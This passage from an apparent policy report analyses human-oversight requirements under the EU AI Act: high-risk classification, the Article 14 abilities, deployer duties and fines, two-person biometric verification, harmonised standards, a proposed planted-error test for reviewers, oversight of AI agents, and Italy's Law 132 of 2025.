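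Annex III classes a recidivism tool as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use it to assess whether someone will offend again. The Act's definition of these authorities covers bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it should include a probation service. The Act bans the tool if it predicts crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. Both rules may not apply to a worksheet like Virginia's, because the Act, like California's law, covers only systems that infer how to generate their output.

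The court research tool is the hardest of the three to classify. Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It clearly covers a chatbot that a judge uses to find out which of two precedents applies, but not the same chatbot when a law firm uses it to prepare arguments, because the firm is not a judicial authority.

If the tool only finds judgments, its provider can try the exception in Article 6(3). This exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must meet one of these conditions:

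- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming court documents by type.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the style of a drafted judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing a case file.

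A system that profiles people can never use the exception, so the recidivism tool stays in the high-risk tier. A search engine for judgments could probably qualify as preparatory. But if it returns 200 judgments and the judge reads the top five, the ranking has influenced her decision, perhaps more than a cautious chatbot would have.

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before sale, register the system and show the documentation to a regulator on request. Like the Canadian officials who score their own software, it has an interest in the answer that brings fewer duties. Registration lets outsiders see and dispute the provider's claim, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that entries for law enforcement are not public.

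The European Commission had to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. On 19 May it issued a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. Comments were due by 23 July, before formal adoption (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk tier under the draft if that person can't in fact overturn the output. This closes the crudest form of the loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A provider could still argue that a court clerk is able to overturn the output, even if no clerk ever has.

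### The five abilities in Article 14

Under Article 14, the provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these abilities would be much easier for an inspector to test than others.

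The overseers must understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. If the provider never tested its X-ray software on children, it should state this in the manual, and an inspector could ask five radiologists whether they know. Monitoring is harder to arrange. If a new scanner causes the software to clear 95% of images instead of 80%, a radiologist working through a list probably won't notice, so somebody needs to track the totals.

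Human overseers must also remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A provider could claim to meet the requirement by displaying a banner warning that AI makes mistakes, and an inspector could confirm only that the banner was there.

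It is easier to test whether staff interpret the output correctly, because there is a right answer. An inspector could show them a few outputs and ask what each means. A score of 0.7, for example, might mean a 70% chance of disease, or only that the scan looks more suspicious than most. In facial recognition, an officer who reads the similarity score as a probability has misread it.

The Act requires that an overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". The provider can build in an override function, but it can't stop a manager from punishing a nurse who uses it. Reversing an output also doesn't always undo its effects. A hospital can call back a patient it wrongly sent home, but reversing a decision to detain someone doesn't restore the week they have already spent in jail.

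The Act requires that a human overseer be able to intervene in the system or stop it, and that the system halt in a safe state. An inspector can test this by pressing the stop button and timing how long the system takes to halt. The definition of a safe state depends on what the system does. If triage software stops and its queue disappears, staff may have a harder time finding the sickest patient, so the software should leave them a usable list. A stop button adds less when the software only advises a judge, who can already ignore the advice.

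### Duties on hospitals and police, and the fines

A hospital that buys the software has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary support and "competence, training and authority". It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them.

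The requirement to give human overseers "support" is the closest the Act comes to regulating how much time they have. If a radiologist has to sign 300 reports in a shift, an inspector could argue that the hospital hasn't supported her, even if she has the right training and full authority. The hospital would reply that she has a good screen and a colleague to call, and nothing in the article would settle the dispute.

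Gardhouse and colleagues argue that there is a larger gap, because the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to put them into practice. This may be too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and the Act requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. If the instructions say that a second radiologist must read every tenth cleared scan, a hospital that doesn't do this has broken the rule. Still, much depends on what the provider writes. Providers have a reason to keep the instructions vague, since demanding ones make the product harder to sell, and telling hospitals to "review all outputs carefully" helps the provider blame them later.

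When a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role. Unlike the GDPR right in the Uber case, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It would help a prisoner whose parole board relied on a score, but not a patient whose diagnosis came from software that is high-risk only as a medical device.

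Breaches of the provider and deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a hospital company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. The maximum fine for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for choosing between the two. Each EU country decides to what extent regulators may fine public bodies, so a public hospital or a police force may face little financial risk.

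| Question | What the AI Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | High-risk systems, even if a person makes the decision | Borderline tools, such as legal search engines |
| Moment | While the system is in use, and before anyone acts on a biometric match | For other systems, whether review comes before or after each decision |
| Who | People with competence, training, authority and support | A licence or a test of accuracy |
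| What the person sees | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The contents of the screen |
| Power | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | Protection for staff who use these powers |
| Time | Not specified | A minimum per case or a maximum caseload |
| Record | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | For most systems, the reviewer's decision and reasons |
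| Breach | Fines, and orders from regulators | Fines on public bodies, and whether the decision stands |

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which compares someone's face or other features with a database without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act also requires the system's logs to identify these people, so an inspector can check whether two were recorded before the deployer acted.

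The Act's requirement that two people verify a match "separately" is better than Detroit's rule that the first examiner must "corroborate" a lead with the second, because a second examiner who defers to the first catches fewer mistakes. But it doesn't expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's decision. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets the two people work for the same organisation and allows one of them to be the system's operator, who may already have picked the suspect from a list. Two names in a log would prove that two people took part, but not that they judged the faces separately.

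EU or national law can also exempt the rule's most likely users, those in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, on the ground that the rule is disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself without such a law. But the Act sets no test for what is disproportionate, and a parliament could cite a shortage of trained examiners. If the police were exempt, a shop that lawfully used such a system would have to check a match more carefully than the police would, even though they can detain the person.

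Article 26 also requires police who search recorded images for a particular suspect to obtain authorisation, at the latest within 48 hours, from a court or an authority whose decisions can be independently reviewed. They don't need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest started with an unknown thief on video, so it would probably have fallen within this exemption.

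Police also may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on the system's output. In Williams's case, a police lawyer could argue that the contractor's identification satisfied this rule, although Detroit's current rules would forbid that arrest.

The record-keeping requirements are stronger. European police must document each use in the case file, whatever its purpose, and report annually to regulators. These records matter because logs need be kept for only six months. Police arrested Williams about ten months after the search, and a force that kept logs for the minimum period would have deleted them by then.

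### How a standard gives a presumption

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators must assume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity.

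Suppose a standard requires triage software to halt within two seconds and leave a readable patient list. A provider whose software passes the test can show the report to the regulator, which then has to explain why if it still thinks the system breaches Article 14. Another provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but will probably spend more on lawyers. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard that omits caseloads doesn't show that a provider has met any duty concerning them.

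CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The numbering has caused confusion because the committee kept dividing the subject. *prSRPS EN 18229*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes an earlier plan in which Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that transparency and human oversight were in Part 3 by March 2026. Part 1 now covers only logging, as the May draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and the latest Part 3 covers only human oversight.

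DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN says the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. Its main audience is organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Because it covers every sector, the draft is unlikely to set specific limits, such as how many X-rays a radiologist may read in an hour. It also helps providers much more than hospitals, which still have to prove that they assigned competent people.

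The draft gives no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission publishes its reference. To save time, the two organisations decided in 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a delayed standard if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. They will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A nurses' union that correctly identifies a missing safeguard could therefore wait years for the correction.

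Late standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the Omnibus that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. This delays the duties for the recidivism tool and the court research tool by 16 months, and those for the X-ray software by a year.

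The delay makes sense for providers, who would otherwise have had to design products to meet standards that hadn't been written, but less sense for some of the duties on deployers. A probation service doesn't need a European standard to choose a trained officer, give her authority to reject a score and keep the records. The EU could have applied those duties first and delayed the rest.

### A clause with planted errors

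*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes ways to verify each of the Act's main requirements. It separates controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests that measure what happens. It lists several tests for robustness, including stress tests and simulated attacks, but all seven of its checks for human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms, for example, that a manual override exists and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. Three of the seven checks concern users' consent and preferences, and these are of little use to defendants, who do not choose to be given a risk score.

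A planted-error test, like the one suggested for the California blood pressure clinic, would measure whether oversight works. For X-ray software, a clause could read:

> Each quarter, the deployer shall give its reviewers at least 200 wrong outputs that an independent body has selected, mixed with ordinary cases and presented at the usual pace. The reviewers shall correct at least 85% of these wrong outputs and shall overturn no more than 2% of correct outputs. The software shall prevent the planted outputs from affecting patients.

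The number of planted errors matters because reviewers can pass a small test by luck. Suppose the regulator wants to be confident that a team catches more than 80% of errors. With 200 planted errors, the team has to correct at least 170. A team with a true rate of 80% would manage this less than 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 99% of the time. With only 50 planted errors, the equivalent pass mark is 45, and a team with a true rate of 90% would fail more than a third of the time. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day could plant 200 errors in a quarter by altering roughly one result in 450.

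The limit on wrong corrections is necessary because a radiologist who rejects every output would catch every planted error. As with judges' overrides, review helps only if it corrects more errors than it adds. When the software is usually right, even a limit that sounds strict can be too loose. If the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 10 remain. If they also overturn 5% of the 950 correct outputs, they add about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 58. If they overturn 2%, they add 19, and the total falls to 29.

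Many reviewers might fail this test. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment probably would have. A hospital whose reviewers failed could change the display, have a second person read the scans, or have radiologists record their own reading first. If nothing helped, the provider would have to show that the software is safe enough without relying on the reviewer.

The test also needs adapting for criminal justice. Nobody should plant a false score in a live bail case, so a court would have to run the test on closed cases. Since no one can know whether a particular defendant would have reoffended, the planted errors should be factual, such as a wrong age or another person's conviction. For facial recognition, the tester could give examiners a candidate list that doesn't include the right person and count how often they pick someone anyway.

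A standard could require the provider to run such a test before sale, much like the usability tests for medical devices. The provider could cover the hospital's later work by including the quarterly test in its instructions, which Article 26 requires the hospital to follow.

### Objections to the European approach

Private standards bodies will settle questions about people's rights. Gardhouse and colleagues report that JTC 21 draws most of its members from industry. Researchers and civil society groups can take part, but many lack the money or don't know about the process. Reading the draft on human oversight costs at least €105.20 in Germany. The companies that sell the software shouldn't decide how many missed tumours or wrongful arrests are acceptable, because that isn't an engineering question.

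Defenders of the system can reply that the standards are voluntary, that the Commission decides whether to publish references to them, and that it can write its own specifications if the process fails. They are also right that legislators would be bad at designing a stop button. The Commission could set the minimum detection rate after public consultation, and the standards body could decide how to measure it. At present, there may be no minimum rate. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even the standard on accuracy gives metrics and methods but sets no required level of accuracy.

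Experts also have no agreed threshold for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough, as an open challenge. An 80% detection rate would be a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but regulators often have to choose a number before everyone agrees on it, as the FDA's eye-screening case shows. The standard could make the choice less arbitrary by requiring radiologists who see the software's result to catch at least as many problems as similar radiologists who read the same scans without it.

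Large fines may push deployers towards paperwork. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters classified the 87 requirements that the Act sets for high-risk systems and found that most concern processes or documents. Only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. A hospital lawyer who worries about a €15 million fine will start with what an inspector can easily ask for, such as training certificates and a signed oversight policy. These can all be in order even if the radiologist signs 300 reports without properly checking the AI's output.

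Documents have some value, as Uber lost in court in Amsterdam partly because it had no evidence of what its reviewers did. But a planted-error test would be harder to pass by filling in a template. A hospital that risks a fine for a bad score will want easy errors, so an outside body should choose them. A first failure should lead to a deadline for improvement. Fines would be more useful against hospitals that skip the test, hide the results or ignore repeated failures.

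AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, pose a more basic problem for Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the article's five abilities depend on a person being able to follow what the system is doing and stop or reverse it in time. An emergency stop works only if someone can anticipate what should trigger it, and a system cannot return to a safe state after an irreversible action. If a hospital agent ordered tests, changed medication and arranged discharges for 400 patients, a nurse watching its activity log would see each action only after it had happened.

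Baum and Laux offer a partial answer they call anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system acts, check how it behaves and then adjust the limits. The hospital could let the agent order routine blood tests but make it wait for a doctor before it changes a dose or discharges anyone. These limits work however fast the agent acts, and an inspector can test them by giving the agent a forbidden task. They don't prevent harmful decisions within the limits, such as cancelling the one blood test that would have revealed an infection. They also remove some of the benefit of having an agent, because each approval takes time, but that delay seems justified for medication and detention.

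### Italy's reserved decisions

Italy has added national rules through Law No. 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025. The law allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but leaves decisions to medical professionals. Patients have a right to know when AI is used. In the courts, only judges may make decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings.

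These rules fill a gap in the AI Act, which requires effective oversight but doesn't generally reserve decisions for doctors or judges. The rules also apply regardless of risk tier, so an Italian judge must still assess the evidence herself even if the provider of a legal search engine successfully claims the exception in Article 6(3). They already apply, while the EU's duties for court tools don't start until December 2027.

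Italy's provision on judges is more precise than Virginia's requirement for the "involvement of a human decision-maker", which a judge can arguably satisfy without reading the file. An Italian judge who lets software decide which witness is credible has delegated a decision that the law reserves to her, even if she signs the judgment. Italy's constitution also requires judges to give reasons for their rulings, so a higher court can examine those reasons. However, it may struggle to tell whether the judge wrote them before or after she saw the software's answer.

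The law provides no comparable record for doctors. It doesn't specify how long a doctor must spend on a decision or what she must look at, so a hospital could comply just by having her sign off. The law may also hinder tools designed to work without a doctor. If a negative result from an eye-screening system counts as a medical decision, an Italian clinic would need a doctor to confirm it. A doctor who confirmed hundreds of these results in an afternoon would comply with the law but probably miss most of the incorrect ones.
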